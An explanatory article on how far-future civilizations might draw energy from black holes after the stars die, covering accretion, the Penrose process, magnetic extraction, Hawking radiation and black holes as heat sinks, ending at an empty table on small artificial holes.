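# Black holes as a power source for civilizations after the stars die

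## What a black hole offers once the stars are gone

Physicists have proposed black holes as a power source for civilizations that outlast the stars. A black hole is a region of space whose gravity is so strong that nothing inside can get out, not even light. Black holes should last far longer than any star, and there are several ways to get energy from one without reaching inside. The topic belongs to physical eschatology, which uses known physics to study the far future of the universe and of life in it. Nobody can test these schemes at full scale, so the literature mostly calculates limits on how much energy a black hole could supply, how fast, and for how long.

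When a star goes dark, most of the energy in its matter is still left to collect, because fusion releases so little of it. A mass M has a rest-mass energy of Mc², which for the Sun is 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the fuel's rest-mass energy, and continuing all the way to iron brings the total to roughly 0.9%.

### Usable energy and a place for waste heat

Having energy is not enough to run anything. The Earth sends back to space almost exactly as much energy as it gets from the Sun, yet life, weather and most of our machines can run on sunlight because the energy arrives at a high temperature and leaves at a much lower one. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin, and the Earth re-emits its energy as infrared radiation, at an average of about 255 kelvin, into a sky at 2.725 kelvin. The entropy of heat (loosely, its disorder) is roughly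 its energy divided by its temperature, so the outgoing radiation carries away more than twenty times the entropy that the sunlight brought in, and living things stay ordered by exporting entropy in this way.

Usable energy, then, is energy that can still do work because its entropy is low and there is somewhere colder to send the waste heat. That colder place is the heat sink. An engine that takes in heat Q at temperature T_hot and dumps its waste at T_cold can do work of at most

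W = Q (1 − T_cold / T_hot)

A heat engine does no work if its source and sink are at the same temperature, however much heat there is. A colder sink also helps computers, because erasing one bit of memory produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A computer at the temperature of today's sky could in principle erase about a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. After the stars die, a civilization needs a hot source to replace the Sun, a sink colder than its surroundings, or both.

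### When the stars go out

The usual timetable comes from *A Dying Universe*, a 1997 review in which the astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin followed stars, galaxies and black holes out to about 10¹⁰⁰ years.

The stars are estimated to last until the universe is about 10¹⁴ years old. Small stars burn very slowly, so one with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts around 10¹³ years, a thousand times as long as the Sun. Galaxies run out of gas for making new stars between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ years, so star formation ends at about the same time as the last stars burn out.

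The age of dead remnants lasts from about 10¹⁵ to 10³⁷ years. White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of ordinary stars, hold 88% of the remnants' mass. Brown dwarfs, which were too small to ignite, hold about 10%, and neutron stars about 2%. This tally leaves out black holes because Adams and Laughlin assumed for simplicity that every heavy star ends as a neutron star. Brown dwarfs occasionally collide and form a small new star, often enough to keep about a hundred shining in a galaxy like ours. By 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ years, close encounters have flung most of the remnants into intergalactic space, so anyone who wants dead stars as fuel would have to gather them before then. Between 1% and 10% of the remnants fall into the galaxy's central black hole, which grows to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ solar masses.

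The age of black holes runs from about 10³⁸ to 10¹⁰⁰ years. By the start of this age, the protons in ordinary matter have decayed, and black holes are the only star-like objects left. They eventually evaporate, the largest last, leaving a thin mix of photons, neutrinos, electrons and positrons.

The date for the end of the stars is more certain than the date for the end of their remnants, because the first comes from well-tested stellar physics and the second depends on proton decay, which nobody has ever seen. Adams and Laughlin took a proton lifetime of 10³⁷ years as representative and gave a possible range of 10³² to 10²⁰⁰ years. Experiments at Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan, have since put the lifetime for one leading mode of decay above 10³⁴ years. If protons last far longer than 10³⁷ years, white dwarfs could outlive stellar-mass black holes, and many dead stars would remain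 during the age of black holes. The proton's lifetime is probably the most important unknown in the timetable for a civilization, since proton decay would destroy both its fuel and its machines.

How long black holes can supply energy also depends on how the universe expands. The review came out a year before astronomers announced that the expansion is accelerating, and it treats acceleration as one possibility among several. If the expansion didn't accelerate, ever larger structures could keep collapsing into ever larger black holes, and the energy need not run out at 10¹⁰⁰ years. Acceleration limits how large a structure can form, and therefore how large a black hole can get.

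### Horizon, spin and area

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, mass, rotation and electric charge completely describe an undisturbed black hole. Charge hardly matters in practice, because a charged hole pulls in opposite charges until it is neutral (Pinochet 2025, *Rotating black holes*). That leaves the mass M and the spin a, which runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the maximum the theory allows).

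Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return. The horizon of a hole without spin has a radius of 2GM/c² (G is the gravitational constant), or about 3 kilometres for each solar mass. At maximum spin the radius is half that. A spinning hole also has an ergosphere, a region just outside the horizon where the rotation drags everything around with the hole and nothing can stand still. The ergosphere touches the horizon at the poles and bulges outward at the equator. Because it lies outside the horizon, an object can enter it and come out again, which makes it possible to extract energy from the hole's spin.

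For energy accounting, the quantity to watch is the area of the horizon:

A = 8π (GM/c²)² (1 + √(1 − a²))

In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a hole's entropy is proportional to this area. A non-spinning hole of one solar mass has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ in units of k, more than 10¹⁸ times that of the Sun. At about the same time Stephen Hawking proved the area theorem, which states that in classical physics, which leaves out quantum effects, the total area of horizons can never decrease. A hole can still lose mass under this theorem. If its spin a falls, the bracket in the formula grows, so M can drop somewhat without A decreasing.

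The best test of the theorem so far comes from a collision of two black holes. On 14 January 2025 the two LIGO detectors in the United States picked up gravitational waves, ripples in space, from the merger of holes of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses. The signal, GW250114, stood out from the noise about three times as clearly as the first detection in 2015. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, estimated the starting areas only from the waves before the merger, and the final area only from the fading vibrations of the merged hole. They discarded the loudest part in between so that the result would not depend on a model of the full collision, which obeys the theorem by construction.

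The final area was larger than the initial total at 4.4 sigma. On a bell curve, that leaves a chance of the order of one in 100,000 that the area did not grow. The figure ranged from 3.4 to above 5 sigma in the main analysis, depending on how much of the signal was cut. Similar work on the 2015 event had reached only about 2 sigma. By the best estimates, the total mass fell from about 65.8 to 62.7 solar masses, as some 3 solar masses left as gravitational waves, yet the formula above gives a total area that grew from about 240,000 to about 370,000 square kilometres. The test assumes that general relativity describes the two original holes while they are still well apart, and the final hole. It does not show that area measures entropy.

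### Hawking radiation

Quantum effects break the area theorem. In 1974 Hawking calculated that a black hole emits radiation as if it were a warm body with temperature

T = ħc³ / (8πGMk)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The mass is in the denominator, so heavier holes are colder. The radiation carries energy away, the hole loses mass, and its horizon shrinks. The total entropy still does not fall, because the radiation has entropy of its own.

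The rest follows, up to a constant, from the ordinary law for glowing bodies, which *Primordial black hole constraints with Hawking radiation* (2022) uses to estimate a hole's lifetime. Power goes as area times T⁴. The area grows as M² and T⁴ falls as 1/M⁴, so the power falls as 1/M². Dividing the hole's energy Mc² by its power gives a lifetime that grows as M³. The constant takes more work, because a hole is not an ideal glowing body and emits different particles at different rates. In *Time Dependence of Hawking Radiation Entropy* (2013) the physicist Don Page considered holes of a solar mass and above, assuming that they emit almost nothing but photons and gravitons (the particles of gravity). His emission rates give

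P = α ħc⁶ / (G²M²) and t = G²M³ / (3α ħc⁴), with α ≈ 3.75 × 10⁻⁵

The formulas give the following values for a black hole of one solar mass and for one of four million solar masses, about the mass of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way.

| Hole without spin | One solar mass | Four million solar masses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon radius | 3 km | 12 million km |
| Temperature | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ K | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ K |
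| Power | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ W | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴¹ W |
| Lifetime | 1.2 × 10⁶⁷ years | 7.4 × 10⁸⁶ years |

Published values for a black hole's power and lifetime differ. A common shortcut treats the horizon as an ideal glowing surface that emits only light. For one solar mass, it gives 9 × 10⁻²⁹ watts and 2.1 × 10⁶⁷ years, which is close enough for most purposes. The 10⁶⁵ years that Adams and Laughlin give for a stellar-mass hole is about a hundred times too short. Their formula produces that figure only if the hole emits about as many kinds of particle as physicists know of, but a hole this cold can emit only massless or nearly massless ones. The correction hardly changes the timetable, since it moves the end of a giant hole of 10¹¹ solar masses from 10⁹⁸ to about 10¹⁰⁰ years.

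These powers are tiny. The larger hole in the table would emit about one photon a day, with a wavelength comparable to the distance from the Earth to the Sun. By comparison, Adams and Laughlin estimate that a white dwarf heated only by proton decay would give off about 400 watts. No known black hole is shrinking at present, because a hole can lose mass only when its surroundings are colder than it is. A solar-mass hole absorbs about 2 kilowatts from the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, which keeps the sky at 2.725 kelvin. If the expansion keeps accelerating as it does now, the background will drop below the hole's temperature of 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin in roughly 300 billion years, though starlight and other radiation will keep the sky warmer for longer.

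Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a real black hole. *Black hole evaporation* (2026), a teaching paper, concludes that astronomy seems to offer little help in checking the theory. Confidence in it comes from the mathematics. Page recounts in *Hawking Radiation and Black Hole Thermodynamics* that Hawking at first suspected the emission was an artefact of the perfectly spherical collapse he had assumed. He tried a collapse that was not spherical and got the same emission, and several later calculations agreed. So the radiation very probably follows from accepted physics.

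### Four uses

A civilization could use a black hole in four ways, which differ in where the energy comes from and in what happens to the hole.

A civilization could drop matter towards a black hole. In this process, called accretion, gas spirals inward, heats up and radiates energy before it crosses the horizon. The energy comes from the rest mass of the fuel, and the hole contributes only its gravity. The hole gets heavier as it takes in matter, and the power stops when the fuel runs out.

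A civilization could also draw energy from a black hole's mass by slowing its spin. In the Penrose process, an object splits inside the ergosphere, the region around the hole where nothing can stay still. One piece falls in, and the other can escape with more energy than the whole object had. The hole loses mass, but the area of its horizon does not shrink. Once the hole stops spinning, only its irreducible mass is left, and no more energy can be extracted this way.

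A civilization could use a black hole as a heat sink rather than an energy source. A solar-mass hole is about 40 million times colder than today's sky, so an engine could absorb heat from the sky and send its waste heat into the hole. Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala's "Life under a black sun" (2017) builds on this idea. The hole slowly gains mass from the waste heat, and the temperature difference shrinks as the sky cools.

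A civilization could also collect the hole's Hawking radiation. Given enough time, this releases the hole's entire rest-mass energy, including the part that slowing its spin cannot extract, and it is the only one of the four uses in which the horizon shrinks. Holes of stellar mass emit far too little to be a useful supply, since capturing all the radiation from 10²⁸ of them would yield less than two watts. Useful power requires a hole far smaller than any that a dying star leaves behind, and a hole that small would be too hot to serve as a heat sink.

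## Energy from infalling matter and from spin

Gas can orbit a black hole indefinitely, as planets orbit the Sun, unless something removes its orbital energy. In a disk, friction removes it. The inner gas orbits faster than the outer gas, so neighbouring rings drag on each other, mostly through tangled magnetic fields, and the gas heats up and glows. As the light carries energy away, the gas sinks to a lower, faster orbit, where friction heats it again.

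The descent ends at the innermost stable orbit. Closer in, no circular orbit is stable, and the gas plunges through the horizon too quickly to radiate much more. The energy released on the way down is the gas's rest-mass energy, mc², minus whatever energy it still has on that last orbit. For a hole without spin, general relativity gives the energy of a circular orbit of radius r as

E = mc² (1 − 2r_g/r) / √(1 − 3r_g/r)

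where r_g = GM/c², about 1.5 kilometres per solar mass. Far from the hole E is simply mc². It falls as the orbit shrinks, reaches its lowest value at r = 6r_g, and then rises again, so gas that is losing energy has no closer orbit to settle into. At 6r_g the gas still has 94.3% of its energy and has released 5.7%.

Gas that orbits in the same direction as a hole's spin can get closer before it plunges. At maximum spin the last stable orbit lies at r_g itself. For any spin, the share of the fuel's rest-mass energy released depends only on the radius of that orbit:

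share released = 1 − √(1 − 2r_g/3r)

Setting r = 6r_g in the formula gives 5.7% again, and r = r_g gives 42%. A real hole probably can't reach 42%. The physicist Kip Thorne calculated in 1974 that the light a hole captures from its own disk keeps its spin below about 0.998, and at that spin the formula gives 32%.

Hydrogen fusion converts 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass to energy. Accretion works with any matter, including the carbon in white dwarfs and even iron, which can't release energy by fusion. A non-spinning black hole would produce the Sun's luminosity by accreting about 74 million tonnes of matter a second, while the Sun fuses about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen a second. At that rate of accretion, one solar mass of dead star would last about 850 billion years.

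A star has to break up before it can form a disk, and a black hole's tides can break it up only if the hole is small enough. White dwarfs are so dense that a hole of more than roughly 10⁵ solar masses would swallow one whole, releasing hardly any light. The hole at the centre of the Milky Way is forty times heavier than that, so a civilization feeding it white dwarfs would have to break them up first.

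The other drawback is that slow accretion is inefficient. The usual reference point is the Eddington limit, the luminosity at which the outward push of light on gas balances the hole's gravity. It is about 32,000 solar luminosities per solar mass of the hole. Below about 1% of the limit, the gas becomes too thin to radiate well and carries most of its heat into the hole. A civilization that uses little power would therefore do better to feed a stellar-mass hole in bursts and store the energy.

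### Collectors around an accreting hole

A Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a hypothetical swarm of collectors around a star. In *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole*, Hsiao, Goto and colleagues (2021) calculated how much energy such a swarm could collect around an accreting black hole. They added up the light from the disk, the hot gas around it (the corona) and the jets, which are narrow streams of plasma that many accreting holes shoot out along their axis. The totals below also include the jets' energy of motion.

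| Hole | Share of Eddington limit | Disk light (solar luminosities) | All sources (solar luminosities) | Closest distance at 3,000 K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 solar masses | 1% | 1,600 | 17,000 | 0.7 times Earth–Sun |
| 20 solar masses | 10% | 64,000 | 610,000 | 4.5 times Earth–Sun |
| 4 million solar masses | 0.1% | 130 million | 1.1 billion | 200 times Earth–Sun |

The disk figures are reliable, since they follow directly from the assumed share of the Eddington limit. The jet figures are much less certain because they come from a relation between jets and disks in distant active galaxies, which Hsiao and colleagues assume also holds for black holes a million times lighter.

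A collector that covered only 2% of the sky around the smallest hole and converted half the light would still supply 16 solar luminosities. At the distance in the table, it would need more than five million times the Earth's surface area. Hsiao and colleagues give a tenth of the Earth's surface, but their figure is for collectors about 15,000 kilometres from the hole, where any solid would vaporise.

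The calculation also assumes a supply of fuel. A companion star can provide it today, but after the stars die a civilization would have to deliver all of it. The smallest black hole in the table, if it had no spin, would consume about one solar mass every 500 million years. If it drew in only thin interstellar gas, it would produce just 0.07 solar luminosities by their estimate, and less once that gas was gone.

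Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, considered much larger holes. Their paper came out of a two-day meeting that Penn State, MIT and the Ultraintelligence Foundation organised on how to search for computers powered by supermassive black holes. The main constraint is heat, because a machine in space can cool only by radiating. Around a hole of a million solar masses shining at the Eddington limit, electronics would have to be about a parsec (3.3 light years) away to stay at 300 kelvin. Around the Milky Way's central hole, which shines at less than a millionth of its limit, about 100 times the Earth–Sun distance would be enough.

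Olivia Curtis told ScienceAlert that a satellite any closer than a parsec to a bright black hole would melt. That limit seems too strict, since material that survives 3,000 kelvin could orbit a hundred times closer. Curtis and colleagues also expect winds and hard radiation to wear away unmaintained panels in less than a million years, and collisions could destroy an unsteered swarm within a few orbits. A signal would take years to cross a parsec-wide swarm.

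One proposal is that a civilization could control its power supply by nudging stars into the hole, or "stoking the fire", and could also store energy in the hole's spin. Accretion adds spin anyway, because gas from a disk carries its rotation into the hole. A hole that starts without spin gets close to the maximum spin by the time it has grown this way to about 2.4 times its original mass.

### The Penrose process

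In 1969 the physicist Roger Penrose described a way to extract energy from a black hole's spin. It relies on objects whose total energy, as measured from far away, is negative. This total is the object's rest-mass energy plus its energy of motion, minus the energy needed to lift it out of the hole's gravity. As Pinochet explains, the last term can exceed the other two combined inside the ergosphere, provided the object moves against the hole's rotation. Someone floating beside the object would still measure a positive energy. When the object falls in, its negative total energy reduces the hole's mass by an equivalent amount.

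The process has four steps:

1. An object with energy E₀ falls from far away into the ergosphere.
2. It splits, throwing one piece backwards so hard that this piece has negative energy, −e.
3. That piece crosses the horizon. The hole's mass drops by e/c², and its spin slows.
4. The other piece escapes with energy E₀ + e.

Since the horizon's area cannot shrink in such a process, some of the hole's mass is out of reach. Demetrios Christodoulou worked out how much in 1970. The irreducible mass is the mass of a non-spinning hole with the same horizon area:

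M_irr = M √[(1 + √(1 − a²)) / 2]

A black hole's spin energy is M − M_irr, where M is the hole's mass and M_irr is its irreducible mass, the part that extracting spin energy cannot reduce. At maximum spin, M_irr is M/√2, so at most 29.3% of the hole's mass can be extracted.

A spin of 0.7 is typical of a black hole formed when two similar ones merge. For a hole of 10 solar masses with that spin, √(1 − 0.7²) is 0.714 and the irreducible mass M_irr is 9.26 solar masses. The spin energy is therefore equivalent to 0.74 solar masses, or 7.4% of the total. That is 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ joules, enough to match the Sun's luminosity for about 10¹³ years.

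The 29.3% figure is often quoted with another, 20.7%, which is the most energy a single object dropped from rest can gain, as a share of its own energy. The table lists both beside the accretion figure because each is a share of something different.

| Spin a | Accretion: share of the fuel's rest-mass energy | Spin energy: share of the hole's mass | Upper limit on one object's gain: share of its own energy |
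| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10.4% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 15.6% | 15.3% | 9.0% |
| 0.998 | 32% | 27% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 42% | 29.3% | 20.7% |

### How fast the pieces must separate

James Bardeen, William Press and Saul Teukolsky raised the main objection in 1972, and Robert Wald sharpened it two years later. For one piece to end up with negative energy, the two pieces must fly apart at more than half the speed of light. If the object was dropped from rest, Wald's inequality requires the falling piece to leave at over 71% of the speed of light. Bardeen and his colleagues could think of no natural force that would do this to a star or a gas cloud.

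Ruffini, Prakapenia and colleagues conclude in *On the single versus the repetitive Penrose process* (2024) that ordinary fission is enough to extract energy from a spinning black hole. For an object that splits at 1.2r_g, just outside the horizon of a hole with maximum spin, they calculate that the escaping piece carries off 14.5% more energy than the original object had. The fragments' speeds satisfy Wald's condition. The gain falls to 7.7% at 1.5r_g and 1.2% at 1.9r_g, near the ergosphere's edge.

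Their solution is valid, but the two pieces together keep only 3.7% of the object's rest mass, so the split has to turn the other 96% into kinetic energy. Nuclear fission converts about 0.1%. A civilization that could convert 96% of any object's mass would already have a far better power source than fusion, and the hole would add at most a 20.7% bonus for an object dropped from rest. The objection therefore stands in practice, even though the process breaks no law of physics.

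### The city around a black hole

The best-known description of the Penrose process in use comes from *Gravitation*, the 1973 textbook by Charles Misner, Kip Thorne and John Wheeler. A city stands on a rigid framework around a spinning hole and produces a million tons of garbage a day. Shuttles carry the garbage into the ergosphere, eject it against the rotation, and fly back out with extra energy, which they deliver to a flywheel that drives a generator. The city gains all the rest-mass energy of its garbage, plus a little energy from the hole's mass. The garbage alone would supply about 10²¹ watts, more than 50 million times humanity's present energy use.

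The shuttles cannot keep extracting as much energy per trip as the first one did until the spin is gone. If they could, 246 objects, each with 1% of the hole's mass, would stop a maximally spinning hole and leave 64% of its original mass. But the hole's mass cannot fall below its initial irreducible mass, which was 71% of the original.

Ruffini, Bianco and colleagues (2024), in *The role of the irreducible mass in repetitive Penrose energy extraction processes*, redid the calculation, updating the hole's mass and spin after each object. If every object splits at 1.2r_g, the sequence stops after 8 objects, with the spin at 0.991 and 1.16% of the hole's original mass extracted. If every object splits at 1.9r_g, it stops after 34 objects, with the spin at 0.857 and only 0.42% extracted.

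Most of the spin energy that the hole loses becomes irreducible mass instead of escaping. About a quarter of the loss escapes in the first sequence and under 3% in the second, where the spin energy drops from 29.3% to 12.9% of the original mass.

Each object falls from rest and splits at its closest approach to the hole. A closest approach at x times r_g is possible only while the spin is at least 2√x − x, which is 0.991 for x = 1.2 and 0.857 for x = 1.9. Below that spin, an object aimed at that radius falls straight into the hole, so the sequence stops.

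These stopping points assume a fixed radius, and a civilization could continue by moving the splits outward until they reach the edge of the ergosphere at 2r_g. There the formula gives a minimum spin of 0.83, so this version of the process could not start on the hole with a spin of 0.7 in the example above. Objects launched at speed can work at somewhat lower spins, but with a smaller gain per object. The number of steps also depends on the objects' mass. Objects a tenth as heavy as the 1% objects should take about ten times as many steps to reach nearly the same total.

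Christodoulou's limit of 29.3% still holds. It applies to a reversible process, which leaves the irreducible mass unchanged. Rueda and Ruffini (2024) point out in *Kerr black hole energy extraction, irreducible mass feedback* that such a process requires each captured piece to barely graze the horizon, with no inward speed as it crosses. Pieces that start their fall at 1.2r_g or 1.9r_g come nowhere close to meeting this condition.

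Electric charge seems to make the reversible limit more reachable in principle. In *Repetitive Penrose process for charged particles in Kerr–Newman black holes*, Alipour, Noori Gashti and Afshar (2026) follow a spinning, charged black hole as it captures charged fragments. At one value of the fragments' charge, almost all the energy the hole loses is extracted. Slightly beyond that value, the irreducible mass would shrink, which the area theorem forbids, and they take this as a sign that their approximation has failed. It is unclear whether anyone could use this process in practice, since real black holes don't stay charged for long.

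### Magnetic fields and jets

Magnetic fields can extract spin energy without splitting anything at high speed. In 1977 Roger Blandford and Roman Znajek considered a spinning hole threaded by magnetic field lines, which currents in the surrounding gas hold in place. The hole acts much like the rotating part of a generator: its spin twists the lines, which carry electromagnetic energy outward. By a rough estimate, the 10-solar-mass hole in the example would produce as much power as the Sun with a field on the order of 100 tesla across its horizon. The strongest reusable laboratory magnets reach about that strength, but only for an instant and in a very small space.

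Rueda and Ruffini note that nobody has yet checked how much spin energy this mechanism wastes as irreducible mass. In the simplest version of the theory, power is greatest when the field lines turn half as fast as the horizon, and about half of the spin energy the hole loses is then wasted. Integrating from maximum spin down to zero gives an estimated yield of about 9% of the hole's mass, compared with 29% if nothing were wasted. For the hole with a spin of 0.7, the yield is 3.5% instead of 7.4%, still enough for one solar luminosity for about 5 × 10¹² years. Field lines that turn nearly as fast as the horizon waste much less energy but deliver much less power, so a civilization that could accept lower power could get more energy in total.

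Rueda and Ruffini study a related process, in which a magnetic field steers charged particles into the black hole. In an earlier calculation of this kind, the irreducible mass grew by only 1% to 10% of the energy extracted, compared with about 3 and 38 times that energy in the two Penrose sequences.

Computer simulations support the magnetic route. In *Efficient generation of jets from magnetically arrested accretion* (2011), Alexander Tchekhovskoy, Ramesh Narayan and Jonathan McKinney simulated gas that drags a strong magnetic field onto a black hole. At a spin of 0.99, the outflow carried about 140% of the rest-mass energy of the infalling gas, so some of the energy had to come from the hole itself. At a spin of 0.5, it carried about 30%, which the gas could supply in principle. Observed jets are also hard to explain by accretion alone, because they carry six to eight times as much power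 as the disk radiates, according to the relation that Hsiao and colleagues use. That relation rests on an assumed ratio between a jet's light and its total power, though, and how jets form is still uncertain.

### Amplifying waves

Waves can also take energy from a spinning hole. If a wave's pattern turns in the same direction as the hole but more slowly, the reflected wave is stronger than the incoming one. Teukolsky and Press calculated in 1974 that the gain could reach 4.4% for light and 138% for gravitational waves. A mirror around the hole would send the light back repeatedly to be amplified again, and a civilization could let some of it out as power.

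In 1971 the physicist Yakov Zeldovich predicted that any fast-spinning body that absorbs waves should amplify some of them in the same way. For light or radio waves, the body normally has to spin far faster than any machine can. Williams (2026) reports in *Researchers Prove Black Theory in a Laboratory Setting* that a team at the City University of New York got around this with a stationary ring of electronic resonators. The team varied the resonators' properties in a timed sequence, so that a pattern moved around the ring as if the ring were spinning. They could make the pattern move faster than light. The ring amplified radio waves that had the right twist.

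According to Physics World's *Artificially rotating system reflects radiation like a black hole* (2026), the loop has three circuits and can handle only three distinct twists. The experiment tests the principle that rotation can amplify waves. Unlike a rotating black hole, the loop had no horizon or ergosphere, and the added energy came from the electronics that drove it.

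## The black hole as a cold sun and as a hot one

A heat engine can run between a black hole and the sky in either direction. While the hole is colder than the sky, the sky supplies the heat and the hole absorbs the waste heat. Once the sky has cooled below the hole's temperature, the roles reverse and the hole acts as a faint sun. All known black holes are colder than today's sky, so only the first arrangement would work now.

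### A planet heated by the sky

*Life under a black sun* (Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala, 2017) calculates how much power the inhabitants of a planet orbiting a black hole could get from the background radiation. This radiation reaches the planet from every direction except the patch of sky that the hole covers, which the paper treats as having a temperature of absolute zero.

Ordinary ground facing the hole would make a poor heat sink, because it also faces the warmer sky around the hole. The model therefore covers the whole planet with ideal light concentrators, so that one part of the surface exchanges radiation only with the hole and the rest only with the sky around it. By a law of optics, the share of the surface that can exchange radiation only with the hole equals the hole's share of the sky.

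The part facing the hole has an area S_C and a temperature T_C, and it radiates waste heat at a rate of σS_C T_C⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴). If the hole covers little of the sky, the collecting area is so large that the engine's hot side stays at the sky's temperature T. An ideal engine then produces a power of

P = σ S_C T_C³ (T − T_C)

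A very cold T_C makes the engine efficient, but it can then get rid of hardly any heat. If T_C is close to T, plenty of heat flows but almost none of it becomes work. The power peaks at T_C = ¾T, which gives

P = (27/256) σ S_C T⁴ ≈ 0.105 σ S_C T⁴

If a black hole looked as big from an Earth-sized planet as the Sun does from Earth, the planet could use only 2,760 square kilometres of its surface to radiate waste heat. The whole planet would produce 910 watts, enough for one small electric heater. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a hole would need a mass of about 90,000 Suns to look that big.

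A closer orbit helps because the hole covers more of the sky and the radiation from ahead of the planet gets hotter. That radiation gains energy as it falls towards the hole, and the planet's forward motion makes it hotter still. Opatrný and colleagues divided the sky into 30 temperature bands and searched for the best way to share the cold area among them.

| Orbit (r_g = GM/c²) | Hole's share of the sky | Hottest part of the sky, relative to 2.725 K | Power for an Earth-sized planet |
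| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant, hole looks as big as the Sun | 0.0005% | 1 | 910 W |
| 6r_g, no spin | 12% | 2.1 times | 200 MW |
| 2.2r_g, nearly maximum spin | 26% | 6.9 times | 6.7 GW |

The 6.7 gigawatts would power a small country. The calculation assumes a spin about one part in 10¹⁴ below the maximum, but a hole spinning more slowly could probably supply the same power, since any hole with a spin above about 0.92 has stable orbits at 2.2r_g.

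The extreme spin comes from the film *Interstellar*, in which astronauts land on Miller's planet, at 1.00004r_g. There the radiation from ahead is up to 275,000 times hotter than normal. Nearly all of the radiation comes from a spot about as big as Neptune looks from Earth, and it delivers 420 kilowatts per square metre, about 300 times as much as sunlight does at Earth. This would heat the planet's surface to about 890 °C.

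Slightly farther out, the background radiation could keep a planet at a comfortable temperature. *Habitable zones around almost extremely spinning black holes* (Bakala, Dočekal and Turoňová, 2020) puts this zone between 1.00042 and 1.00090r_g. The hole needs a spin within 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the maximum, and at least 163 million solar masses to keep its tides from tearing the planet apart. Such holes may not exist, because a hole that grows by accretion probably stops spinning up at about 0.998 of the maximum. The zone also moves inward as the sky cools, and a planet near the hot edge would be outside the zone after about a million years of the planet's own time. *Life on Miller's Planet* (Schnittman, 2019) finds a similar habitable orbit at 1.00036r_g, but notes that starlight would outshine the background radiation near the centre of a galaxy.

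### The reverse Dyson sphere

Opatrný and colleagues also considered a reverse Dyson sphere, a shell around the hole that absorbs background radiation on the outside and sends its waste heat inward. It needs no concentrators, because any waste heat that misses the hole lands on another part of the shell.

The same power formula applies if the shell is much larger than the hole. Gravity bends passing light into the hole, so the hole absorbs like a sphere with 2.6 times the radius of its horizon, and the effective area is

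S_C = 108π G²M²/c⁴

With today's sky, the limit is about 250 watts for a hole of one solar mass. The limit grows as the square of the mass, so the four-million-solar-mass hole at the centre of the Milky Way could supply 4 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 200 times humanity's present energy use. Less than a kilogram of gas a second spiralling into the same hole would release as much power, if the gas radiated efficiently.

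### The sky cools too soon

Opatrný and colleagues suggest that such schemes might matter once the stars have died, though they concede that the universe's accelerating expansion will leave less power available. A simple calculation shows that the sky would be far too cold by then for them to work.

The temperature of the background radiation falls in proportion as space stretches. For the sky to match a solar-mass hole at 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, space has to stretch by a factor of

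2.725 / (6.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁷ ≈ e^17.6

If dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, distances will eventually grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 17.5 billion years. That follows from the present expansion rate and from dark energy's share of the universe's energy, about 69%. The sky therefore becomes colder than the hole after

17.6 × 17.5 billion years ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ years

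Heavier holes are colder, but space expands exponentially, so the sky soon becomes colder than they are too. This takes about 6 × 10¹¹ years for the Milky Way's central hole and 7.5 × 10¹¹ years for a hole of 10¹¹ solar masses. The smallest red dwarfs will shine for about 10¹³ years, so the sky will be colder than every black hole long before the last stars die.

The power runs out even sooner, because it depends on the fourth power of the sky's temperature. After 100 billion years, the shell around the Milky Way's central hole would produce about 350 kilowatts instead of 4 × 10¹⁵ watts.

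Without acceleration, and with matter dominating the expansion, distances would grow only as the ⅔ power of the universe's age. The sky would then match the solar-mass hole at an age of

13.8 billion years × (4.4 × 10⁷)^(3/2) ≈ 4 × 10²¹ years

In that case black holes would still be colder than the sky when the stars went out, at around 10¹⁴ years. But the sky would be at only 0.007 kelvin, and the shell around the central hole would produce about 200 kilowatts. If dark energy fades, the date should lie between these two cases. Inside galaxies, starlight will keep the sky warmer while stars shine. A black hole is therefore usable as a cold sun mainly while civilizations still have stars nearby, which are a much better source of energy.

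### A hot sun the size of a proton

After the changeover, an engine can take heat from the hole and send its waste into the sky. Opatrný and Richterek (2012), in *Black hole heat engine*, calculated the work from an ideal engine that runs until the hole has evaporated:

W = Mc² (1 − T_sky / 2T_hole)

Here T_hole is the hole's temperature at the start, and the sky's temperature stays fixed. An engine that starts as soon as the two temperatures are equal gets half of the hole's rest-mass energy, and one that starts when the sky is much colder than the hole gets nearly all of it.

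Only a very small black hole radiates useful power, because the power is proportional to 1/M², where M is the hole's mass. The hole's lifetime is proportional to M³. A hole of 6 × 10¹¹ kilograms, the mass of a cube of rock 600 metres on a side, would be about the size of a proton. If it emitted only light, it would give a gigawatt for about 6 × 10¹¹ years.

However, a hole this hot also emits electrons, positrons and neutrinos. With these included, standard emission formulas give about 20 gigawatts and a lifetime of roughly 20 billion years. About half the power would be in neutrinos, which pass through almost any collector. A hole three times as heavy would be closer to the light-only estimate, emitting about a gigawatt of collectable radiation for some 700 billion years.

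### Making and feeding small holes

Astronomers have never found a hole this small. Crane and Westmoreland (2009), in *Are Black Hole Starships Possible*, asked whether a civilization could make one to run power plants as well as spacecraft. They settled on holes of around a million tonnes. A one-million-tonne hole is far smaller than a proton and emits nearly 3,000 times as much power as humanity uses.

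| Mass (million tonnes) | Radius (10⁻¹⁸ m) | Power (10¹⁵ W) | Mass lost per second | Lifetime if not fed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
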